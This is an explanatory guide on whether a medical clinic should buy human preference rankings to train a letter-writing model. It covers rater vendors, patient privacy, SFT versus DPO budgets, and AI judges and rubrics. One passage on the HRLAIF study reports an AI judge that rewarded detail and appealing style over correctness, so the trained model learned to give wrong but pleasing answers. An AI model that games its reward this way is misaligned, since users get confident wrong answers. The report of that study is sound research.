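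The raters' choices also differed from the researchers'. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary copied from the original, since that is a quick way to judge accuracy. The model trained on 60,000 of these judgements copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles.

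Live collection still seemed to produce better summaries. Raters compared the model trained with live collection to one trained on 60,000 rankings of the original model's summaries, and preferred the live version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The researchers had doubts about the judgement of this kind of rater, so I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gain.

 For the fiction tasks, live collection made no difference, and 5,000 comparisons were enough.

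Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect rankings in batches from then on, finishing training on one batch before collecting the next on the improved model's answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a similar compromise for DPO, generating a batch of answers before training and mixing the resulting pairs with older data. The clinic could divide its 5,000 prompts into five rounds of 1,000, with the latest version of the model writing the drafts for each. Each round would take its 20 doctors five weeks.

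### Finding a vendor and specialists

The clinic may have trouble getting a vendor's attention. Vendors can organise only so many raters, and Lambert says they favour large budgets, influential brands and customers who might spend much more later. A newcomer may struggle to get data quickly, and the clinic's whole order is smaller than the contract Lambert calls small. The clinic might do better with a new vendor, as Interconnects suggests that start-ups could build their business on the customers Scale AI turned away.

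Specialists are harder to book than general raters, and buyers have to reserve those in mathematics and coding weeks in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Scale AI Work Following Startup's Meta Deal* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI needed more data expertise than Scale, its supplier, could provide.

Well-organised projects can recruit many doctors. *ClinAlign* (2026) had a pool of 111 physicians and used three physicians' preferences for each of 7,034 items. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the scoring criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models. If each worked five hours a week, 111 doctors could finish the clinic's rankings in less than five weeks.

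Other medical projects have far fewer doctors. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which studied decisions about hospital patients, had four, two for each of its specialties. Four doctors giving five hours a week would need 125 weeks to complete the clinic's order. If the two doctors in a specialty disagreed, they would also have no third colleague to break the tie.

One response is to use people with less experience. Neal Shah runs CareYaya, a start-up that was building an AI trainer for people who care for dementia patients. In *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024), he said his labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because the work needed gerontologists, dementia experts and veteran caregivers. He was enlisting healthcare students and college professors to reduce costs. The labelling may have included more than rankings, and Goldman doesn't report the results. The clinic could similarly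 have students judge clarity and kindness while doctors check the medical content.

Small languages have fewer speakers to recruit. When OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to write better Icelandic, the head of the language technology company Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers. According to OpenAI, they gave the model prompts and judged four possible answers to each. They had been working for several weeks by March 2023, according to the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023). Few companies could recruit volunteers this way, because the project had government support and a national language to protect.

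Even fewer people qualify when the work requires a profession as well as a language. Harðarson and colleagues relied mainly on one attorney to evaluate their summaries of Icelandic court rulings. The attorney ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings, and two other legal experts ranked the summaries for five of those rulings. The best model had an average rank of 2.20 and the runner-up 2.36. With one main rater and 25 rulings, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

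### Projects that stop without notice

Vendors can recruit people quickly partly because they can end the work at short notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, Katya, joined a Mercor project writing prompts, example answers and scoring criteria. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Another worker heard for five weeks that her project was about to restart. When it did, she had more to do and less time for each task.

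The screenwriter Ruth Fowler had similar experiences. In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), she counts 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. According to an extract in Longreads (2026), four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies such as Mercor have scrapped thousands of contracts and then restarted the work at much lower pay.

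Even people with a contract may not get many hours. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At the average rate of $110 an hour that EconoTimes reported for October, $133 covers a little over an hour's work a day.

This affects buyers too, because raters who have learned the clinic's instructions may have left by the second round, and their replacements will need calibrating again. Time pressure can also make the work worse. One retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor had cut her time for each task from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help. Her job was to write prompts that models would fail on, but a rater in a hurry could just as easily ask a chatbot which letter is better, and the clinic would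 then pay a doctor's rate for a judgement that costs a cent from a chatbot.

### Records that outsiders may not see

A rater has to read the patient's notes to judge a letter properly. In the United States, federal privacy rules generally let a clinic give identifiable records to a contractor only under a written agreement about how the contractor will use and protect them. Lawyers' duty of confidentiality restricts what they can do with client files. A team therefore needs legal advice before it sends such material to a vendor, and it may be told not to send it.

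The clinic could remove names, dates and other identifying details first. Someone would have to do this for 5,000 sets of notes and check the results. Removing these details could also leave raters unable to judge the letters properly, because they can't check a follow-up date that is no longer in the notes.

Data can also leak despite a contract. Mercor told its staff on 31 March 2026 that a security incident had affected its systems. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused its projects there, leaving the contractors on them unable to log hours. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the incident had exposed its proprietary training data, and said its users' data was not affected. If the clinic had been a customer, its patients' notes could have been at risk.

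A change of ownership can create a similar worry. When Meta made its deal with Scale AI in 2025, Fortune reported concerns that Meta might gain insight into its rivals' work, and Google reportedly planned to stop working with Scale. Records can also get out through raters. If the retail expert's prompts had contained patient notes, she would have passed them to two more companies.

Harðarson and colleagues didn't have this problem, because Iceland's supreme court publishes its rulings. Bob Rogers, who runs a data science company, told Goldman that platforms such as BeeKeeper AI let companies share experts without exposing their private data to one another. But if the clinic can't find a lawful way to show its notes to outsiders, it can ask only its own doctors, and paying a vendor won't shorten the 25 weeks.

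## Deciding whether a domain project needs human rankings

Before the clinic commits its doctors to 25 weeks of ranking, it should ask whether the rankings would improve its letters enough to justify the work. Many teams that adapt a model to one field collect no rankings and stop after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on documents they already have.

### Why domain projects often stop at SFT

No survey seems to have counted how many domain projects skip human rankings. The closest is a systematic review, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, which lists 18 studies that fine-tuned a model for a particular counselling task, such as showing empathy or setting goals. Only three used RLHF. Some of the other 15 may have used DPO, which the review doesn't count as RLHF, but three is still low for a field that depends so much on tone.

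Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 clinical studies in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*. Seventeen used retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. Seven used fine-tuning, and 11 combined the two. These categories don't separate SFT from preference training, but since retrieval was the most common approach, a clinical team's main alternative to rankings may be retrieval without any training.

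Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, found that applied studies from 2023 to 2025 moved towards combining the two methods. The reward in reinforcement learning can come from an automatic check, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean more teams are paying raters. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) adapts a base model to medicine with reinforcement learning alone.

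Papers usually don't discuss the methods a team chose not to use, so readers have to infer most of the reasons for going without human rankings.

The starting model has usually had preference training already. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, built a system that replies to hotel reviews. They started from the chat version of Llama 2, a model family for which Meta had bought more than a million comparisons. That model is already polite and answers the question, so a team that starts from it needs to add only what is particular to its field. Further training can weaken what the model learned earlier, including its safety behaviour, so the team still has to test for that.

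Many projects also need correct answers more than pleasing ones. *MediQAl* presents a set of French medical exam questions and uses only SFT to train BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, on them. An exam question has a right answer, so a doctor's ranking of two wrong ones would add little. The same goes for diagnosis. In one of the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed, a fine-tuned model gave a patient with cancer a higher score than a patient without it about 91% of the time. Medical records already contain the labels for that kind of training.

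Organisations also tend to keep answers and throw away drafts. Wang and Ge had a public collection of 500,000 hotel reviews, each with a single reply from a manager and no worse reply to compare it with. The clinic's files similarly contain the letter the doctor sent but not the deleted draft.

The high cost of expert annotation has led many medical studies to generate their training data instead, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026). One model it describes, EHR-R1, learns from reasoning that a pipeline generates from patient records and a database of medical relationships. In *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list fast adaptation and efficient training as the advantages of SFT, and complex feedback mechanisms, unstable training and heavy use of resources as limitations of RLHF.

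Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine. Law firms and banks also have archives and questions with right answers, but they may choose their training methods for other reasons. *HuatuoGPT-3* cites a legal model, Unilaw-R1, that uses reinforcement learning, so SFT is not the only method used in law either.

A team might go without rankings for these reasons, but rankings could still help. Whether they would depends partly on how much data the team can afford.

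### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preferences

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) examines how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. It reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems.

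The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. At each size, the researchers tried using all, three quarters, half, a quarter and none of the budget for SFT. For instance, with 10,000 examples and a quarter used for SFT, the model trained on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. The main models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

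SFT alone did best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. With more data, the best mix shifted towards preference data, and the researchers suggest about three preference pairs for each demonstration. The mix could matter more than the amount of data. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Raghavendra and colleagues recommend SFT alone below 1,000 examples and a mixture of SFT and preference data above 10,000. The better choice between those sizes is unclear, so a team with 3,000 examples would have to test both. They also found that in maths even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

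When the researchers spent nothing on SFT and applied DPO directly to a base model, the smaller models improved little or not at all, and even the largest improved only modestly at maths. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO raised maths performance by 15–20%.

The problem was the style of the answers. The base model often answered a maths problem with a single phrase, whereas the training examples worked through it in numbered steps. DPO discourages large departures from the starting model, so the model had difficulty producing a style it had almost never used. Lowering β, which weakens this constraint, helped slightly. A few demonstrations helped much more because they taught the model the style before DPO began.

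In one test problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice that, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200. After training on 10,000 preference pairs without SFT, the model wrote numbered steps but repeated the same meaningless sum five times. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations and training on 9,000 preference pairs, it answered $104.

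The clinic probably won't have this problem if it starts from a chat model, because chat models already write complete answers. It might have a milder version of it if its letters have an unusual layout.

### When one kind of example costs more

The comparisons so far assume that a demonstration costs the same as a preference pair. For maths and instruction following, Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the cost of a demonstration relative to a preference pair, using ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5.

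The 2:1 cost ratio of demonstrations to preference pairs came from their own GPT-4o bills, which were $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference pair. For human work, they estimate a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1. But the prices they cite, $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference, give a range of 0.75:1 to 1.5:1, so a human demonstration may cost less than a human preference.

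At most of these ratios, spending more of the budget on preferences after some initial SFT gave better results. Spending it on SFT was better only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a preference judgement.

Both conditions could apply to the clinic. If a doctor takes two minutes to check that an old letter is fit to imitate, each demonstration costs $5. One doctor's judgement of a pair costs $25, so the ratio is 1:5. With three doctors judging each pair, it is 1:15, outside the range the researchers tested.

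The budget leaves out computing because it costs so little, but the figure given, $0.00001 per example, is too low. Renting a chip cost $1.75 an hour, and training on 10,000 examples took about an hour, which comes to $0.000175 per example. Leaving it out is still reasonable with human labels, which at $0.50 each cost nearly 3,000 times as much as the training. A machine label at $0.001 costs only about six times as much, so a team that uses machine labels should include computing in its budget.

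The study is only a rough guide for the clinic. GPT-4o wrote the maths demonstrations, scored the answers that went into the maths preference pairs, and judged the finished models' summaries and helpful answers. The results are therefore better evidence about preference pairs in general than about human rankings. In the helpfulness task, the demonstrations were the highest-rated answers in a dataset, so the "SFT only" models had already benefited from ratings.

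The researchers also tested only methods that learn from pairs collected in advance, namely DPO and the related method KTO. They did not test reinforcement learning with a reward model. They assumed a team that starts with a base model and no labelled data, whereas the clinic would start with a chat model and several years of letters. The threshold of 1,000 examples could be quite different for a team like the clinic's.

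### Getting contrast from demonstrations alone

Unlike a demonstration, a preference pair shows the model an answer to avoid. In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model which answers to avoid without using preference pairs.

When a model is asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, a right and a wrong reply can be identical until the last token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the right reply makes all the shared words more probable, but the wrong ending may remain likely too.

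Their method, discriminative fine-tuning, has the starting model write several answers to each prompt and treats them as probably worse than the demonstration. Training raises the score of the demonstration and lowers the scores of the generated answers. In the simpler of its two versions, an answer's score s is its average log-probability per token, and the loss for one prompt is

loss = τ log( average of exp( (s(generated) − s(demonstration)) / τ ) ).

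The average is over the generated answers, and the constant τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the ones to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Suppose τ is 1, the doctor's letter scores −1.0 and two generated letters score −0.8 and −1.5. The two exponentials are 1.22 and 0.61, so the first generated letter gets two thirds of the downward push and the second one third. This makes sense if the generated letters are bad, because the more likely one is the mistake the model is closer to making.

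In principle, the loss should cover every possible wrong answer, but the method can't add them all up. It instead keeps a running estimate for each prompt, based on the few answers it has sampled. When Guo and colleagues turned it off, performance clearly fell.

After training with the method on 395,000 maths examples, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 79.15% on a grade-school maths test, compared with 77.7% for a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. On a harder test the scores were almost the same, at 28.3% and 28.2%.

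A more general test used 61,000 examples. The researchers told the starting model that it was an unhelpful assistant so that its generated answers would be reliably bad. The average score over seven benchmarks was 61.8 with SFT, 62.8 with discriminative fine-tuning and 63.0 with SFT followed by DPO. Discriminative fine-tuning did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval2, where GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended requests. Guo and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher and that their model's answers were shorter. Still, AlpacaEval2 is closer to letter-writing than most of the seven benchmarks, which consist largely of questions with right answers.

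A bigger problem with the general test is that its demonstrations were the winning answers from a preference dataset. Guo and colleagues discarded the losing answers, but someone or something had already compared each pair and picked the better one. The result suggests that a team can do without the rejected answers, but it doesn't show whether unselected demonstrations would work as well.

Using a model's own answers as bad examples can also make the model worse. On the same 61,000 examples, a method called SPIN, which puts such answers into the DPO loss, averaged 57.8, well below plain SFT. Another method, SimPO, reduced the grade-school maths score to 2.6%, compared with 45.3% for SFT.

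Discriminative fine-tuning would take no extra time from the clinic's doctors, but it relies on their letters being better than the model's drafts. A doctor in a hurry may have sent two curt lines where a current model would write a clear and kind letter. Training on that example would push the model away from the better letter.

### A domain study that used preference pairs

Wang and Ge faced the clinic's situation, with an archive that contained answers and no comparisons, and decided to make preference pairs anyway.

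The manager's reply to each review became the chosen answer, and GPT-4 wrote a worse one by following rules drawn from research on customer complaints. According to that research, complaints mainly about slow or inflexible procedures are better answered by explaining the problem and putting it right, so GPT-4 wrote replies to them that emphasised apology and appreciation instead. For complaints mainly about rudeness or indifference, it wrote replies that emphasised explanation. No person compared two replies to make this data, although the paper's title refers to "human preferences".

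The researchers trained on only 1,200 of the 500,000 reviews, and 1,000 of those 1,200 were negative. They chose long replies to the negative reviews and used a language model to filter out poor ones, such as replies that insulted the guest.

Some replies also contained facts that weren't in the reviews. One manager, for example, explained that the motel had been fully booked and the cheaper rooms had gone. A model trained to write such replies from the review alone learns to make things up, so Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract these facts from the replies and add them to the training inputs.

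The table shows how closely each system's replies matched the managers' in meaning, according to an automatic measure called BERTScore. Higher is better.

| System | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, with no further training | 0.154 | 0.237 |
| GPT-4 | 0.178 | 0.285 |
| SFT on the reviews and replies | 0.109 | 0.283 |
| Full method without the added facts | 0.124 | 0.353 |
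| Full method without the preference pairs | 0.172 | 0.336 |
| Full method | 0.209 | 0.386 |

Adding the preference pairs raised the score by 22% on negative reviews and 15% on positive ones, compared with the version that had the added facts but no pairs. But on negative reviews, the added facts raised the score by 69%, about three times as much as the pairs did. Plain SFT on the archive made replies to complaints worse than the model's replies without fine-tuning.

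Invented facts explain much of this. Annotators checked replies to 40 negative reviews and found an average of 5.8 invented facts per reply from the version without the added facts, compared with 0.07 from the version with them. Inventions are more serious in a patient's letter than in a hotel's reply, because a made-up dose is dangerous. Before the clinic pays for rankings, it should check how often its old letters contain facts missing from the notes.

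The model did learn something about style from the pairs. For complaints mainly about procedures, the share of replies that followed the advice from the research rose from 4% without the pairs to 22% with them. That is a large relative improvement, but 78% of replies still didn't follow the advice.

BERTScore has a weakness here because it gives higher scores to replies that resemble the managers', which the training treats as the best ones. Three people who had stayed in hotels also compared replies to negative reviews, and they preferred the full method's for 72% of the reviews and GPT-4's for 7%. They didn't evaluate the version without preference pairs, so we can't tell how much the pairs contributed to this result.

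The evaluators also preferred the full method's replies to the managers' own. For positive reviews, they chose the model's reply 50% of the time and the manager's 39%. This undermines the assumption that the manager's reply is always the better one in a pair.

### What the rankings are for

Wang and Ge replaced raters with a set of rules about complaints. Whether such a replacement is good enough depends on what the raters would have contributed. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

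When raters serve as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. InstructGPT's raters mostly had this role, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If a rater and a designer disagree, the designer can overrule the rater.

Raters supply evidence when they know something the designers don't. They need expertise if the evidence concerns a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, and they should represent a group of people if it concerns what that group thinks or feels.

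Authority means the raters have a right to decide, even if the designers disagree. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. He argues that they must be a random or representative sample of the population and that the designers must agree to accept their decisions.

How to handle disagreement depends on the raters' role. A majority vote among three doctors makes sense for a dose, because there is a right answer. But if 60% of patients find a letter reassuring and 40% find it alarming, a majority vote would hide the 40%, and the clinic needs to know about them. For the same reason, the clinic shouldn't drop patients from the panel for disagreeing with the others.

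Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate questions, with suitable raters and instructions for each. InstructGPT's raters had to decide whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that instruction didn't specify whose idea of harm to use, so some may have applied OpenAI's and others their own.

The clinic's plan to have doctors pick the better letter has the same fault. Here is how the questions might divide:

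| Question about a letter | Role of the raters | Suitable raters | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow the clinic's style? | Extension | Staff who know the style | A language model with a written style guide |
| Is the dose right? | Evidence about a fact | Doctors or pharmacists | A program that compares the letter with the prescription |
| Will it frighten patients? | Evidence about patients | A varied group of patients | A language model, after checks against real patients |
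| Should bad news arrive by letter before a doctor calls? | Authority | Representatives of the patients | None |

Extension is the easiest role to fill without raters. The designers know what they want, so they can write it down, look at a sample of the substitute's choices and correct the ones they dislike. A substitute can supply evidence about facts if it has access to a reliable record. Evidence about patients is harder to supply, because a model's guess about what frightens them is useful only as far as it is accurate.

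A substitute can't provide the authority of human rankings, because that authority depends on who the raters are. A language model represents nobody, even if it always makes the choice that patients would have made. It can, however, apply principles that a representative group has chosen to new cases, and the authority then comes from the group. Coyne describes a version of AI feedback called Collective Constitutional AI that works this way.

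Doctors aren't the best raters for every row of the table either. They know what "benign" means and have read thousands of test results, so they are poor judges of what will frighten someone without that experience. The $375,000 budget would pay for their expert judgment of doses, which a program could often check, and for their inexpert judgment of what frightens people.

If the raters only apply the clinic's judgement, the clinic is clearly responsible for what the letters say. Coyne warns developers against advertising their raters as independent while quietly overruling them, because the raters then appear to share responsibility for decisions they didn't control. The clinic shouldn't tell patients that a patient panel approved its letters if the medical director made the final decisions.

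### A decision procedure for the clinic

The clinic can find out most of what it needs to know before it pays for any training on rankings.

1. Test the starting model as it is. The clinic gives a current chat model the notes from 200 old cases and a written style guide, and a doctor lists the faults in its letters. At ten minutes a letter, this takes 33 hours and costs $5,000. If the faults are few and doctors can easily correct them before signing, the clinic can stop here.

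2. Compare the old letters with the notes. Where a letter contains a fact that the notes lack, the clinic adds the fact to the training input or leaves the letter out. A language model can do the first pass, as GPT-4 did for the hotel replies. The finished system will also need access to those facts when it writes new letters, or it will have to leave a gap for the doctor to fill.

3. Fine-tune on up to 1,000 good letters. At two minutes each, checking them takes another 33 hours and $5,000. A doctor then compares the trained model with the starting model on 100 new cases, for about $2,500. If the training has made the letters worse, as it did for hotel complaints, the clinic goes back to the starting model or to step 2.

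4. Sort the remaining faults by who could settle them. A program can catch wrong doses and dates. A better style guide may deal with abbreviations and layout. If the worry is that letters alarm people, the clinic should show some to patients. What remains for the doctors is whatever they can recognise in a letter but can't write down as a rule.

5. Find out whether the doctors agree about what remains. Two doctors separately choose the better of two drafts for 200 cases, which takes 67 hours and costs $10,000. If they were both tossing coins, they would usually agree on between 43% and 57% of the cases. Agreement in that range means that the doctors have no clear shared preference for the model to learn, and the clinic shouldn't buy rankings from them.

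6. If they agree much more often than that, buy a small batch. One doctor judging each of 1,000 pairs would take 167 hours and cost $25,000. The same money would pay for checking 5,000 more old letters, so the clinic should compare the two, perhaps by spending $5,000 on each and testing the results.

The first five steps cost about $22,500 in doctors' time. The clinic seems unlikely to need the sixth, since it has plenty of letters, can check most of the dangerous errors against its records and needs patients, not doctors, to judge whether a letter is frightening. In a clinic with no archive, doctors would have to write every demonstration. If writing a letter took 20 minutes, each demonstration would cost $50, twice as much as one doctor's judgement of a pair. At that price, Raghavendra and colleagues' results suggest collecting a few hundred demonstrations first and then, if the budget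 covers thousands of examples, mostly preferences.

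## Using a model as the judge, with people for the hard cases

If the clinic decides it needs preference pairs, a language model could judge all 5,000 for about $50, while having three doctors judge each pair would cost $375,000. The model's labels are worth having only if it picks the letters that doctors and patients would have picked. How often it does depends on the task, the criteria in its instructions and whether anyone checks the pairs that are hard for it to judge.

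### How AI feedback works

AI feedback changes one step of RLHF. The model in training still writes several answers to each prompt, but another model, the judge, picks the better one instead of a person doing so. The idea goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They had a model revise its own answers according to written principles, and trained a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful answers. Their reward model still learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. Lee and colleagues at Google, who priced a machine judgement at about $0.06, call this the first work on RLAIF but point out that it did not directly compare AI feedback with human feedback.

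In Lee and colleagues' procedure, the judge's prompt starts with instructions on what makes an answer good, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. The original prompt and two answers, numbered 1 and 2, come next. When asked to reason before choosing, the judge consistently made choices closer to people's. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped on only some tasks.

The researchers recorded the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as its next token, then swapped the two answers, asked again and averaged the results. Suppose the clinic's judge gives draft A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when A comes second. The average is 55%, a slight preference for A that neither order alone would have shown.

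A reward model can train on the 55% as it stands. If d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and p is the judge's averaged probability for A, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, so training aims for a score difference d of only 0.2 when p = 0.55, but 2.9 when p = 0.95. Standard DPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer, so for a pair as close as p = 0.55, a clinic using DPO would either mark A as chosen or drop the pair.

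### An early match between AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues' experiment, first released in 2023, is the best-known comparison of human and model labels. It covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The human labels came from public datasets, and a large version of Google's PaLM 2 judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 on each set of labels, then had people rank the resulting models' answers.

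| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in this table was statistically significant. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT.

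Both trained models wrote longer answers than the SFT model, which may have won them some votes, but they still beat it after a correction for length. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method brought a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone, though they suspect other ways of mixing them could work. This is a reason for the clinic not to buy a few hundred doctors' judgements and simply add them to the model's.

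The judge didn't have to be larger than the model in training. When the small PaLM 2 judged the summaries, people preferred the resulting model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. In another version, the small model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. If it gave a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the score was 7.4, which the researchers then rescaled. People preferred this version to SFT for 74% of summaries and 66% of helpful conversations. Direct scoring also avoids a weakness of the usual method, in which the reward model learns from early answers and becomes less reliable as the writing of the model in training changes.

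These results are stronger than most in this field because people, not another model, evaluated the answers. But the human labels came from ordinary raters judging Reddit posts and general conversations, so matching them is easier than matching a doctor's judgement of a dose.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent used GPT-3.5 to judge nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. After the model was trained on these judgments, people preferred its answers more often than before but found fewer of them satisfactory.

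In a check of 500 pairs from each main category, the judge agreed with people on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for maths and 48% for multiple-choice questions (guessing would give 50%). It tended to reward detail and an appealing style even when the answer was wrong, so the model learned to write that way.

Li and colleagues fixed this with a staged method for maths and multiple choice:

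1. The judge compares each final answer with a known correct answer.
2. Every correct answer beats every wrong one. Two wrong answers count as a tie, and the reward model learns nothing from them.
3. The judge compares the reasoning of the correct answers, step by step.

Accuracy rose to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple choice, and from 59% to 68% across all categories. On the 240 test prompts, plain AI feedback produced 11 fewer satisfactory answers than the starting model (a fall of 4.58 percentage points), while the staged method produced 5 more (a rise of 2.08 points). With so few prompts, the gain of 5 could easily be chance. The gap of 16 answers between the two methods is better evidence that the stages helped.

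The method needs known answers, which somebody has to supply if the dataset doesn't include them. The clinic already has some in its patient records, so its judge could check each draft's dose and follow-up date against the patient's record, reject any draft that gets either wrong, and compare only the rest on tone.

Li and colleagues' cost comparison contains a mistake. They put human labelling, with three annotators, at 6.3 yuan per pair and about 150 yuan for a prompt with nine answers. But nine answers make 36 pairs, which would cost 226.8 yuan at that price. The staged AI method cost 0.35 yuan per prompt, so human labelling would cost about 650 times as much, not 430 times as their figure implies. Ranking all nine answers in one reading should cost less than labelling each pair separately, though.

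### What newer judges get right

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use much better judges than GPT-3.5 but still find large differences between tasks. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o matched the paper's reference labels on 79% of pairs of Reddit summaries and 75% of pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between a chatbot's replies.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested smaller open models as judges. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, matched 90% of the labels in the Nectar dataset and 71% in UltraFeedback, but only 47% in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 had labelled the first two datasets and people had labelled the third, so the 90% measures agreement between two models and doesn't show that the judge would agree with a clinic's patients. HH-RLHF is also a difficult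 test, since its human raters agreed with one another only about 63% of the time.

The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed at chance on all three datasets, and 300 automated attempts to improve its prompt made almost no difference. A team that wants to save money with a very small judge should test it first.

### Judging against written criteria

A rubric replaces the question "Which letter is better?" with a list of narrower ones. The clinic could check whether a letter gives the follow-up date, explains each medical term and tells the patient whom to call. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a letter that met only the first and third criteria would score 4/6, or 0.67. The clinic could use this score to compare two letters or to rate one on its own, and a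 doctor could see which criteria a letter had missed.

People can write criteria for each prompt, as doctors did for HealthBench, or one list for a whole task. It is cheapest to have the judge write its own criteria for each prompt. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, measured how well that works on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs chosen to be hard to tell apart. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the right answer.

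| Criteria | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Written by the judge | 59.0 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| Learned from preference pairs | 82.8 | – | – |
| Written by people | 83.1 | – | – |

An open model scored 24 points higher when it judged with criteria written by people than with criteria it wrote itself, and did far better than GPT-5.4. The model could apply good criteria but was bad at writing them. Sun and colleagues explain that models write general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, which both answers usually meet, while people write criteria that distinguish the two answers, such as whether a particular safety warning is present.

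The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because RubricBench leaves out the easy ones. People also had to write these criteria separately for each prompt. If that took a doctor ten minutes a case, writing criteria for the clinic's 5,000 cases would cost $125,000, the same as having one doctor judge every pair.

Sun and colleagues' alternative (third row of the table) learns criteria from existing choices. They took 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, and asked a model what distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one. They merged the results into a shared bank of criteria and trained a small network to select the relevant ones for each prompt. They then looked for pairs that the system still got wrong or barely got right, had a model write plausible but worse answers to the same prompts, and derived new criteria from those. After three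 rounds, the system used six criteria for each prompt.

To compare answers A and B, the system computes

F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ.

Here αᵢ is how relevant criterion i is to the prompt, wᵢ is its learned importance, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict. The verdict starts at 1 if only A meets the criterion, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The judge then adds 0.25 if A does better on the criterion or subtracts 0.25 if B does. A wins if F is positive. For example, suppose only letter A gives the follow-up date, so z is 1.25 for that criterion. Both letters explain the medical terms, but B explains them better, so z is −0.25 for that one. If α times w is 0.5 for the date and 0.8 for the terms, F is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.425, and A wins.

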